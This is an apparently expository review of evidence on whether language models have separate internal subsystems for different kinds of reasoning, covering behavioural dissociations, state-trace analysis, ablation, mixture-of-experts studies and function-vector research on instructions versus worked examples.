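Zhang's claim that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot multiply is too strong. Zhang says such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if their gates can take majority votes, and places multiplication outside it. Multiplication of two whole numbers is in fact in TC⁰, although training may not find a way to do it within those limits.

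A single mechanism with limited computation would produce much the same gap. A model can learn to describe long multiplication from textbooks, because the method is the same for all numbers. But the answer depends on which of the 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers it is given, and a model that answers immediately has to compute it in a fixed number of layers. The school method takes 9 single-digit multiplications for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit ones, before any adding. If this explanation is right, models should succeed on small problems, fail on large ones, and improve when they can write down intermediate results.

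That is roughly what happens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without a chain of thought, while even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones. Zhang could reply that models have memorised more of the three-digit products. But that would be a limit on what the networks can store and compute, and would not show that the model explains with one pathway and calculates with another.

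Allowing more reasoning makes an enormous difference. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), answers had to be right to 15 significant digits:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 14.2% | 6.6% |
| Maximal | 97.8% | 91.4% |

These results don't contradict Zhang's narrower claim, which excludes models that write out long reasoning or use tools. Zhang treats both as workarounds. But in a chain of thought, each written step becomes input for the next, so the model's knowledge of the procedure guides its calculation. Any disconnection between the two must occur only before the model writes something down.

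Models still make mistakes on long procedures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes correct Python code but makes mistakes when it tries to follow the code itself. The errors tend to appear where a variable changes value, which suggests that the model loses track of intermediate results. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models, Sol and Opus, worked through chains of symbolic operations. At a depth of 15 and without tools, Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Opus got 6. In one deeper test, accuracy was 1% without tools and at least 88% when the model could run code. Running code moves the calculation out of the model, so the improvement fits both Zhang's account and the limited-computation one. The decline with depth is easier to explain as an accumulation of errors.

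Zhang also applies the diagnosis to relationships between people. Zhang cites an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) in which models trained on 1,000 invented statements of the form "A is B" recalled them almost perfectly in that direction, but only 7% of the time in reverse. Here the researchers knew what the models had been trained on, and the order of the words in the training text was enough to create the gap.

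### Deduction, induction and abduction

Philosophers distinguish deduction, which draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, from induction, which generalises from cases, and abduction, which proposes an explanation for an observation. If models were reliably better at one than another, the three might depend on different parts of the model. But that comparison requires tests that are equally hard in other respects, and researchers don't agree on what to test. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on abduction, found that some researchers ask models to invent explanations while others ask them to choose from a list. Two abduction scores may therefore measure different skills.

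Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, used unusually closely matched materials, with 216 deduction problems and 216 abduction problems built from the same terms and patterns of premises. For example, the premises might be that all things that were in the bag are white and that these balls are white. It doesn't follow that the balls were in the bag, so the correct deductive answer is "neither" of the conclusions on offer. But "these balls were in the bag" is a good hypothesis for why they are white, so it is the correct abductive answer.

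With no worked examples, GPT-4 scored 72% on deduction and 42% on abduction. Splitting the problems by their correct answer changes the picture.

| GPT-4, no worked examples | A conclusion is correct (108 problems) | "Neither" is correct (108 problems) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 100% | 44% | 72% |
| Abduction | 83% | 0% | 42% |

Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from the "neither" problems. In the abduction test, "neither" is the correct answer exactly when a conclusion follows deductively. For example, if all white things were in the bag and these balls are white, the balls must have been in the bag. Abe and colleagues mark that answer wrong because it is a deduction. A model with one general tendency to pick a conclusion over "neither" would lose marks on both tests, and more on abduction, where the tempting conclusion is also logically valid. So a weaker subsystem for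 abduction isn't needed to explain most of the gap.

In a study by Abe and colleagues, eight worked examples raised GPT-4's deduction score to 96% and lowered its abduction score to 29%. Llama-3-70B showed a much smaller gap with the same prompts, scoring 85% and 75%. Without the examples, GPT-4 chose the right hypothesis on 83% of the problems that had one, so it didn't lack the ability. The examples may have changed how it interpreted the task. The study capped answers at ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and its newest models date from 2024. All four models scored lower on abduction than on deduction with both kinds of prompt. We would expect this if the abduction test were simply harder as scored, and a double dissociation would require at least one model with the reverse pattern.

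In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) compared induction and abduction in the same invented worlds. They generated trees of fictional categories, hid some of the facts, and asked models to infer the hidden facts from observations. An inductive problem might describe three members of a category who are all cute, and the model should infer that every member is cute. An abductive problem might give an individual's properties and ask for the category that explains them. The height of the tree set the difficulty.

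With trees of height 1 and a single hidden fact, all seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, scored above 80% on induction, abduction and a task that combined them. Accuracy generally fell as the trees got taller. Even at the same height, an inductive problem may be harder than an abductive one because it may need more steps. But on simple problems drawn from the same world, no model failed at one kind of reasoning while succeeding at the other.

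### What scores across many models can show

Another approach is to give many models many tests and see which scores go together. Two tests correlate positively if models that do better than average on one tend to do better than average on the other. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden scores that would account for all the correlations. With a single factor, and with scores rescaled to have the same average and spread on every test, the equation is

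score of model i on test j = loading of test j × factor of model i + remainder

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores correlate with the factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variance in those scores that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.81 corresponds to about 66%.

Early analyses disagreed about how many factors there are. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors weren't independent, as comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

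Newer and larger samples point to one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in creativity tests, where one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six areas of creativity, and 76.8% after a statistical adjustment for reasoning ability. This suggests that creativity scores don't just duplicate reasoning scores. However, the adjustment removes only what the reasoning measure captures, so other effects of model size and training remain.

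These analyses compare models that differ greatly in size and training, and a bigger model with more training data tends to be better at most things, whatever its internal organisation. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, for example, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The results are therefore not evidence that models use one shared mechanism for everything.

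Suppose every model had ten completely separate modules, one for each of ten tests. Suppose also that a module's quality depended partly on the model's overall scale and partly on chance differences specific to that module. If scale contributed three times as much variance as chance, the correlation between any two tests would be

3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

and one factor would account for 75% of the variance, the same figure as in the sample of 156 models. Removing one of these modules would still leave the other nine tests untouched. Hearts and livers are similar in this respect. Both are much heavier in elephants than in mice, so their weights correlate strongly across species, but they are separate organs.

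Finding several factors wouldn't prove that models contain separate subsystems either. If some developers trained mainly on code and others mainly on conversation, coding and conversation scores could form two factors even if the same neurons within each model handled both.

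## What evidence would tell separate subsystems from prompt sensitivity?

Researchers can change a single model's prompt or activations and compare the effects on two tasks. This is more informative than correlations across many models, which can't show how any one model is organised.

### What behaviour can show

Suppose a new prompt raises accuracy on task 1 and does nothing for task 2. Psychologists call this a single dissociation. Perhaps the prompt engaged a part of the model that only task 1 uses, but the tasks may simply differ in difficulty. Let u be how strongly a prompt engages a single, all-purpose reasoning mechanism, let d be the difficulty of a task, and suppose that

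accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(d − u))

Suppose accuracy on every task is a logistic function of a single quantity, u, minus the task's difficulty, and a prompt raises u from 0 to 2. Accuracy rises from 27% to 73% on a task of difficulty 1, from 0.7% to 4.7% on a hard task of difficulty 5, and from 98.2% to 99.8% on an easy task of difficulty −4. In a 50-question test, that is about two more correct answers on the hard task and one more on the easy task. The prompt would therefore seem to help with only one kind of reasoning, although all three tasks use the same mechanism.

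A crossover, in which a prompt helps task 1 and hurts task 2, is stronger evidence because, under the equation above, no change in u can raise one accuracy and lower the other. The comparison has to be between prompts on the same task. Suppose a model scores 40% on task 1 and 50% on task 2 under prompt A, and 80% and 70% under prompt B. It does better on task 2 under prompt A and on task 1 under prompt B, but both accuracies are higher under prompt B, so a single variable that affects task 1 more steeply would explain the results. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), warns of the same mistake with brain-damaged patients and calls it a resource artefact.

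Even a real crossover may come from a single variable that has opposite effects on the two tasks. In Abe and colleagues' syllogism tests, for example, GPT-4 picked a conclusion too often. A prompt that made it answer "neither" more often would raise its accuracy on the problems where "neither" is correct and could lower it on the rest. The prompt would do this by changing one bias, without switching the model from one reasoning ability to another.

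Testing more prompts helps. Here are invented accuracies for four of them:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 45% |

In state-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, a researcher plots accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other, with a point for each prompt. If one underlying variable produced all the points, and if each accuracy only rises or only falls (or stays unchanged) as that variable increases, the points must lie on a curve that only rises or only falls. Prompts A, B and C fit a rising curve, but prompt D doesn't, because its higher score on task 1 would mean that it has more of the underlying variable than C, and then its score on task 2 should be at least 70%. A falling curve doesn't fit either, because both accuracies rise from A to B.

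Small samples can create such a pattern by chance. With 100 questions per task, each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. If the true accuracies were (60, 47.5) for B, (77.5, 47.5) for D and (77.5, 70) for C, they would fit a single curve, and every measured figure would be within 2.5 points of its true value. With 1,000 questions per task, the standard errors fall to about 1.5 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

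The assumption about direction can also fail. The four prompts might make the model write more and more working, in the order A, B, C, D, while task 2 benefits from some working but suffers from too much. One variable, the amount of working, would then account for all four points. Ashby (2014), in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, objects on these grounds that a model with only one varying parameter can generate any state-trace plot. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, reply that researchers who know nothing about how a measure relates to what it measures couldn't draw conclusions from any experiment. A researcher who gets a pattern like the one in the table still has to decide whether a second variable or a measure that peaks in the middle is more plausible.

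### Two variables are not two subsystems

Even if further tests rule out chance and too much working, and two variables are necessary, the same neurons and attention heads could handle both. For example, prompt D might contain a fact that only task 1 needs, such as the number of days in a leap year. It would then differ from the other prompts in both the information it provides and how strongly it engages the model's reasoning, which makes two variables.

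Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, used small neural networks whose workings they knew completely to demonstrate the problem. The networks learned two kinds of sequence, one in which the third item of each triplet always matched the first and one in which it always differed. The researchers trained some networks at a learning rate of 0.15 and others at 0.4, changed nothing else, and plotted progress on one kind of sequence against progress on the other. The points fell on two separate curves, which would normally be taken as evidence of two processes. Yet all the networks had the same design, with no separate systems competing to produce the answer.

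Dunn and colleagues accept this limit. State-trace analysis estimates how many variables a manipulation affected, and they say that no statistical procedure can count "systems", because psychologists haven't defined the word well enough. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, re-analysed studies of human reasoning and category learning and found that many of the dissociations were consistent with one variable. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that this was not evidence for or against multiple systems.

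### Controls for a prompt experiment

A researcher who finds a pattern like prompt D's should first check that it holds across different wordings of the same kind of prompt. Suppose accuracy varies across paraphrases of a prompt with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one wording of each prompt, the difference in accuracy between C and D has a standard error of 5.7 points from wording alone, which is larger than the 5-point difference between them on task 1. With ten paraphrases of each, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

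The prompts should also give the model the same information. If D contains a useful fact, a worked example or a clearer description of the answer format, the researcher can add it to the other prompts or remove it from D.

Length and computation are harder to equalise. A model runs all its layers for every token it reads or writes, so a prompt that leads to 200 tokens of working uses far more computation than one that leads to a single letter. "Let's think step by step" is designed to produce longer answers, so comparing it with a prompt for a direct answer does not control for computation. Comparing two instructions under the same fixed budget of written tokens removes much of this difference, although models may use the budget differently.

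Finally, any crossover should reappear on tasks that played no part in finding it. Even if two prompts work equally well on both tasks, random error will make each look better on one of them about half the time. Sixteen prompts make 120 pairs, so someone who compares them all will find many crossovers, and a few may be large. A new set of problems that need the same kind of reasoning is a much fairer test.

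### Tests inside the model

Ablation can help identify which parts of the model produced an answer, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. If prompts C and D engage different subsystems, ablating some part should lower accuracy under D and leave accuracy under C almost unchanged. Ideally, ablating another part would do the opposite.

This first test checks whether a part of the model is necessary for a task, and its result depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Setting them to zero is common but risky, because activations are seldom zero in normal use and a zero can disrupt later layers even if the part had nothing to do with the task, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Replacing them with an average disrupts the model less, and patching in activations from a similar prompt disrupts it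 less still.

A model can keep an ability after losing a part that normally contributes to it, if it has a backup. A removal that leaves the ability intact is therefore weaker evidence than one that damages it. But even when removing a part damages the ability, the model may need that part for something other than reasoning, such as reading the question.

The complementary test is sufficiency, or whether a circuit can do the task with everything else ablated. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Some tasks involved grammar and word meaning, and others involved reasoning or facts. Circuits from different groups shared few components, but so did circuits within the grammar group. However, when the researchers ran one task through another task's circuit, circuits from the grammar group did better on other tasks in that group than on reasoning or facts. Counting shared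 components and swapping circuits can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether two abilities are separate.

Testing whether an ablation is selective requires control tasks that are about as hard as the target task. If an ablation reduces u by 2 for every task in the equation above, accuracy falls from 98% to 88% on an easy task but from 73% to 27% on a harder one. The controls should also resemble the target in length, vocabulary and answer format, and the researcher should compare the result with random ablations of the same size. Even with these controls, failing to find selective neurons doesn't rule out separate subsystems, because *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows that separable subspaces can exist in networks whose neurons each contribute to several tasks.

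Another useful control is a model that can't do the tasks. If its neurons divide up in the same way as a capable model's, the division probably reflects the words in the problems rather than the reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used the old model GPT-2 as this control in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. GPT-2 separated language tasks from the rest, but unlike the capable models, it didn't separate formal, social and physical reasoning from one another.

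The last test is whether the result replicates across answer formats as well as models. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons by how much they contributed on different kinds of text. Two samples from the same category shared on average 67% of their top neurons when both were multiple-choice and 61% when both required a written answer, but only 35% when the formats differed. So if all the logic problems in an experiment are multiple-choice and all the arithmetic problems require a written number, the researcher could mistake a difference in answer format for two reasoning subsystems.

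### Double dissociations without modules

A double dissociation is the strongest result these tests can give, but it has a well-known counterexample in a 1995 study by the psychologist David Plaut. The study used a neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. According to Bullinaria, the underlying model learned 40 words and had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with extra layers in between. These layers included "clean-up" units that refined the meaning after a first attempt.

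In a neural network that reads words, cutting connections from the letters to the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Human patients show the same pair of deficits: one could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another read 13% and 67%. The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although standard reasoning would infer them from these deficits. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections that refine meaning, while the abstract words depended more on the direct route from the letters.

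Bullinaria replies that the two damaged places did different work, so the disagreement is mostly over whether to call them modules. That seems right. Similarly, a double dissociation in a language model would show that two kinds of reasoning depend on different parts to different degrees. To show that a part is dedicated to one of them, the researcher would need to test many other tasks and, ideally, work out what the part computes.

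Small networks can also produce misleading double dissociations, because a single unit can matter so much that it behaves like a module, and removing a few units at random can produce dissociations in either direction. Bullinaria and the cognitive scientist Nick Chater found that these double dissociations disappeared as they enlarged their networks. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) describes a network with a single mechanism, in which the apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers can damage the same language model a thousand times to see how often a striking case turns up, which neurologists can't do with a patient.

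Neither reply removes the objection completely. Bullinaria damaged a network that had no modules and got a strong double dissociation between irregular items that were common in training and regular items that were rare. Frequency protected the irregular items, regularity protected the rare ones, and how fast each deteriorated depended on the type of damage. Kinds of reasoning probably differ in frequency and regularity too. Control tasks should therefore be about as common in the training data as the target task, which is difficult to arrange for a model whose training data is secret.

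### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand fully, the MOS 6502 family processor in early Atari consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the console could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of them.

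Some transistors were thus necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and Donkey Kong happened to need a circuit that the other games didn't. The logic of selective damage would still label these Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would extend to other games.

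Solving a word problem takes reading, recall, arithmetic and writing, so an ablation that ruins performance on a maths benchmark might have hit any of these. Jonas and Kording had a similar problem when they removed transistors from a processor running video games. They argue that the removals would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. For language models, this means using short problems that differ in one step, then testing the ablation on new tasks that share that step.

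They also argue that locating a function is only the beginning of understanding it. This objection matters less here, because whether two abilities use separate parts is a question about location. Someone could answer it without knowing what each part computes, just as a technician can establish that a console's graphics chip and processor are separate without understanding how either works.

### Calibrating the tests on models with known parts

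Jonas and Kording recommend first testing methods on artificial systems whose structure is known. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built language models that can be used this way. They copied every layer of an existing model four times and assigned one copy each to language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one of the four copies, or "experts".

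The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked solutions in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to an expert. They then trained the router on the same solutions, and finally the whole model on 939,000 general examples. The specialisation largely survived this last stage. In versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Removing the language expert hurt every test. The mathematics results therefore fit the logic expert's intended role, but some tests in a broad reasoning benchmark drew on several experts.

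AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers, which are pairs of matched stimulus sets that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions responding to one mental task more than another. The results were mixed:

| Localizer | Stimulus pairs | Where the most selective units were |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding problems | 100 | Mostly in the logic expert, as intended |
| Language | 240 | In the language expert in early layers, but the world expert in later ones |
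| Thinking about other minds | 10 | Only partly in the social expert, with some improvement in the larger model |

If researchers had used these localizers on an ordinary model, they would probably have underestimated how separate social reasoning was. Ten pairs may be too few. The language result is harder to interpret, because the labels describe what the builders intended. After 939,000 further examples, the world expert may have taken over some language processing in the later layers, in which case the localizer was right.

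Researchers could also use a model like this to check whether the prompt experiments can detect subsystems. Its router records which expert handles each token, so they could reword prompts, see whether the tokens go to different experts, and test whether the accuracies on two tasks then no longer lie on a single curve. If the accuracies stayed on one curve even when the experts changed, state-trace analysis would be too insensitive to detect subsystems of this kind.

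Ordinary mixture-of-experts models also have routers and experts, usually many small feed-forward networks in each layer, but the design is meant to save computation. Nobody assigns the experts to kinds of reasoning, so these models don't provide more test cases.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether the experts in Command A+ had specialised. This Cohere model has 218 billion parameters and sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. For each of mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, they picked out a family of 16 experts that the router favoured on such material. Before removing any, they wrote down two criteria for a module. Removing the family had to do clearly more damage than removing 16 random experts, and the damage to any other ability could be at most a third of the damage to the ability the family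 was picked for.

Only the Arabic family passed convincingly. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) from 8.2 to 49, with much less damage elsewhere. The Spanish family passed on one set of texts, but on another, removing it damaged Arabic so much that the result was right at the threshold. The result for mathematics depended on the measure. The family looked selective when measured by the probability the model gave to correct solutions, although not under a stricter statistical rule. It looked less selective when measured by accuracy, which fell 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning when the family was removed. The accuracy tests were small, and the 16-point drop represents only four of 25 questions. Still, a result that changes with the measure isn't a secure basis for claiming a mathematics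 module.

Language seems to shape the experts in other models as well. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), researchers disabled the experts that only one language used, then measured accuracy on mathematics problems in several languages. Disabling these experts in early and late layers lowered accuracy in that language and hardly changed it in the others. In the middle layers, accuracy barely changed in any language. These experts probably help the model read the question and write the answer, while experts that all the languages share do more of the reasoning.

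Some evidence points the other way. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), experts in the early layers of one model contributed similarly to every task, but the contributions of experts in deeper layers differed between arithmetic, language and factual recall. Results from Zhou and colleagues may explain the conflict. In six models, two samples of text from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of their most important neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. The neurons for each domain were spread, though unevenly, over experts that also served other domains. Specialisation therefore exists, but it doesn't closely follow the boundaries between experts. It is also specialisation by subject, and two medical questions can require quite different kinds of reasoning.

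### What each reading predicts

In the table, prompt A scores higher than prompt B on the same task. The prompts might select different subsystems, engage the same machinery to different degrees, or differ mostly in how their answers are scored. Either of the first two could produce a real and lasting gap in accuracy, so ablation is the clearest way to tell them apart.

| Test | Separate subsystems | Shared machinery | Measurement |
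|---|---|---|---|
| Sound scoring and many paraphrases | Gap remains | Gap remains, with gradual differences between wordings | Gap mostly disappears |
| Accuracy on two tasks under several prompts | Points can leave a single curve | Points stay on one curve, unless a prompt informs only one task | Points return to one curve after rescoring |
| Equal information and computation | Gap remains | Gap narrows if hints or extra working caused it | Little effect beyond that of rescoring |
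| Ablating a part that A depends on | Accuracy falls under A but hardly under B | Accuracy falls under both | Accuracy falls under both, once scored properly |
| Copying activations from A into a run with B | A part that was idle under B starts to contribute | Parts already active under B become more active | Format of the answer changes more than its correctness |
| New answer formats and other models | Same division reappears | No stable division between prompts | Differences follow the answer format |

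## Do different prompts for the same task use different internal machinery?

A user can ask a language model for the capital of Egypt with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with worked examples, such as a list of other countries and their capitals for the model to continue. The task is the same either way, so comparing the two prompts directly tests the selection reading. Two of the main studies seem to contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and worked examples depend on mostly different attention heads, while Yang and colleagues found that the two depend on mostly the same heads.

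### Function vectors

Much of this research builds on a method from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. For the task of giving opposites, it works like this:

1. Give the model prompts that contain ten pairs of opposites and a new word. Keep the prompts it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". The examples no longer show what the task is, and the right answer becomes less probable.
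3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the right answer is that head's causal effect.
4. Do this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the task's function vector.

If ā(h, t) is the average output of head h on task t, and A is the set of heads kept in step 4, then

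effect of h = P(right answer, with the output of h set to ā(h, t)) − P(right answer)

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the heads h in A

To test the vector v(t), Todd and colleagues added it to the last token's activations, about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed a prompt that didn't show the task. This prompt was either a single word with no examples or a list of shuffled examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, plurals and capital cities.

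| Model | Word alone | Word alone, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only words the model got right when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

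The vector seems to work much like a switch, in that it triggers the task but doesn't perform it. It had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers, which suggests that those layers normally perform the task once the vector has specified it. There also isn't a separate group of heads for each task. The same ten of GPT-J's 448 heads supplied the vectors for every task, with a different output for each.

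The vectors also worked in other prompt layouts. Across 20 of them, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on single words from 6.2% to 40.0%, although the results varied widely between layouts. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective vectors come almost only from the colon just before an answer, and that the researchers could not get function vectors to work on single words in Google's Gemma 3 models.

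### Instructions and examples use mostly different heads

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions. They had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 simple tasks, such as "Map country names to their capitals". Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so they replaced each instruction with text of similar length and probability that didn't describe the task: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. When the prompt contained no instruction, the resulting vectors raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

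They then compared the 20 heads with the largest effects under each kind of prompt. The two sets shared 4 heads in the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and 7 in the two with 3 billion. These overlaps are small, but much larger than chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average in the larger models, which have 1,024 heads (20 × 20 / 1,024), and 0.6 in the smaller models, which have 672.

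A fixed cutoff can make two sets look more different than they are, because a head that ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions counts as unshared. Davidson and colleagues also measured how much each set mattered for the other kind of prompt, which avoids this problem. These are the average effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points of probability per head:

| Heads found using | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
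|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Each set mattered most for its own kind of prompt. Its smaller effect on the other kind could come largely from the four heads that the sets share. If those four had an average share of the 1.47-point effect with examples, they would contribute 0.29 of the 0.37 points in the bottom row. The division therefore seems real and not just a product of the cutoff.

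Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once. In three of the four models they examined most closely, accuracy was higher than with either vector alone, so the two vectors might carry different information. As a control, they added the same vector twice, and in some models and tests this worked about as well as adding one of each. Some of the benefit therefore came from a stronger push in the same direction. The control did less well when they chose the best layer for each intervention, so the vectors may still complement each other.

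Function vectors show which heads can restore a task, but ablation is a better test of which ones a prompt needs. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a search for heads whose removal would disable one kind of prompt and spare the other. The researchers chose the heads using five tasks and tested the result on a sixth. On plurals, the accuracies were:

| Heads removed | With examples | With an instruction |
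|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Chosen to disable instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Chosen to disable examples | 0% | 21% |

The middle row is what the selection reading predicts. The bottom row fits that reading much less well, because removing the heads for examples also ruined most of the answers to instructions. In the middle row, the model could still form plurals when it saw examples, so it had lost its means of getting from an instruction to the task rather than the ability to form plurals.

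Davidson and colleagues have further evidence that following an instruction and doing the task are separate steps. They took instruction vectors from models trained to follow instructions and added them to the base versions, which lacked that training. Accuracy rose substantially in several base models, though not in the Llama-3.2 ones. The base models that improved could already do the tasks, and further training had mainly improved their response to instructions.

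### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues looked instead for heads whose output includes a word for the task. They called a head a lexical task head if, for at least 10% of prompts of a given style, the ten highest-ranked words in its translated output included a term from a list for the task. They studied 17 simple tasks, and 13 models in all.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave the 73% overlap between instructions and examples. The criterion is loose. The researchers also wrote the lists themselves, but lists written by three other language models picked out similar heads. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, so not just any two prompts would have overlapped this much.

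The shared heads also had similar effects whichever prompt their outputs came from. When Yang and colleagues copied these outputs into the bare prompt "Japan:", they helped whether they came from prompts with examples or prompts with instructions. Outputs from prompts about Japan's currency didn't help, even though the two tasks share some heads. Across the 17 tasks, the copied outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of performance.

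### Weak signals and competing tasks

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms varied fourfold between prompts, which needs another explanation if the same heads respond to every prompt. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how strongly the heads respond, because the response was weaker when a prompt failed. Adding worked examples to a prompt strengthened the response. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

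These are correlations, and a prompt with more examples differs in other ways too. To test for a causal effect, Yang and colleagues replaced the lexical task heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones, which repaired some of the prompts but not all. As the signal grew, more of the heads that look up facts, which they call retrieval heads, gave the right answer. The lexical task heads seem to affect the answer indirectly, by influencing what the retrieval heads look up.

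Multiplying activations can push a model beyond anything a prompt would cause. When Yang and colleagues amplified the heads for "Python" in a model writing JavaScript, a moderate increase made it switch to Python 90% of the time, but a larger one made it repeat the word "Python". So the repairs show that a stronger signal is enough to fix some failures, but not that a weak signal caused them. The answers that stayed wrong must have had some other cause, such as a missing fact or a problem in other heads.

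Prompts can also fail because they suggest a competing task, as in the earlier example in which the model named a car's country instead of its maker. A test with lists of numbers shows how large this effect can be. The model had to choose the even number from each pair, and the examples were:

| Prompt | Examples | Even number chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 | 94% |
| Ambiguous | [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 | 0% |

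The prompts differ only in the order of 3 and 4. In the ambiguous prompt, both answers are even, but both also come first in their pairs. The heads for "first" became more active, and those for the intended task became less active.

A fall in accuracy from 94% to 0% can come from a change in which task the model infers from the prompt, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a tiny change in the prompt switched off a subsystem. The model could still pick out even numbers, but the examples in the ambiguous prompt fit "first" just as well, so the result isn't clearly a failure.

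### How both results can be true

The overlaps of 4 in 20 and 73% measure different things. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the right answer. Yang and colleagues selected heads whose outputs could be read as a description of the task, and found that these were largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The difference makes sense, because a head can influence the answer even if its output contains no words for the task. When Todd and colleagues decoded the function vector for English-to-French translation into words, they got nonsense, although the vector worked. A search for readable outputs could easily miss the heads behind such a vector. Conversely, a head's output may clearly describe the task, but the head may have too little effect on its own to rank among the top 20.

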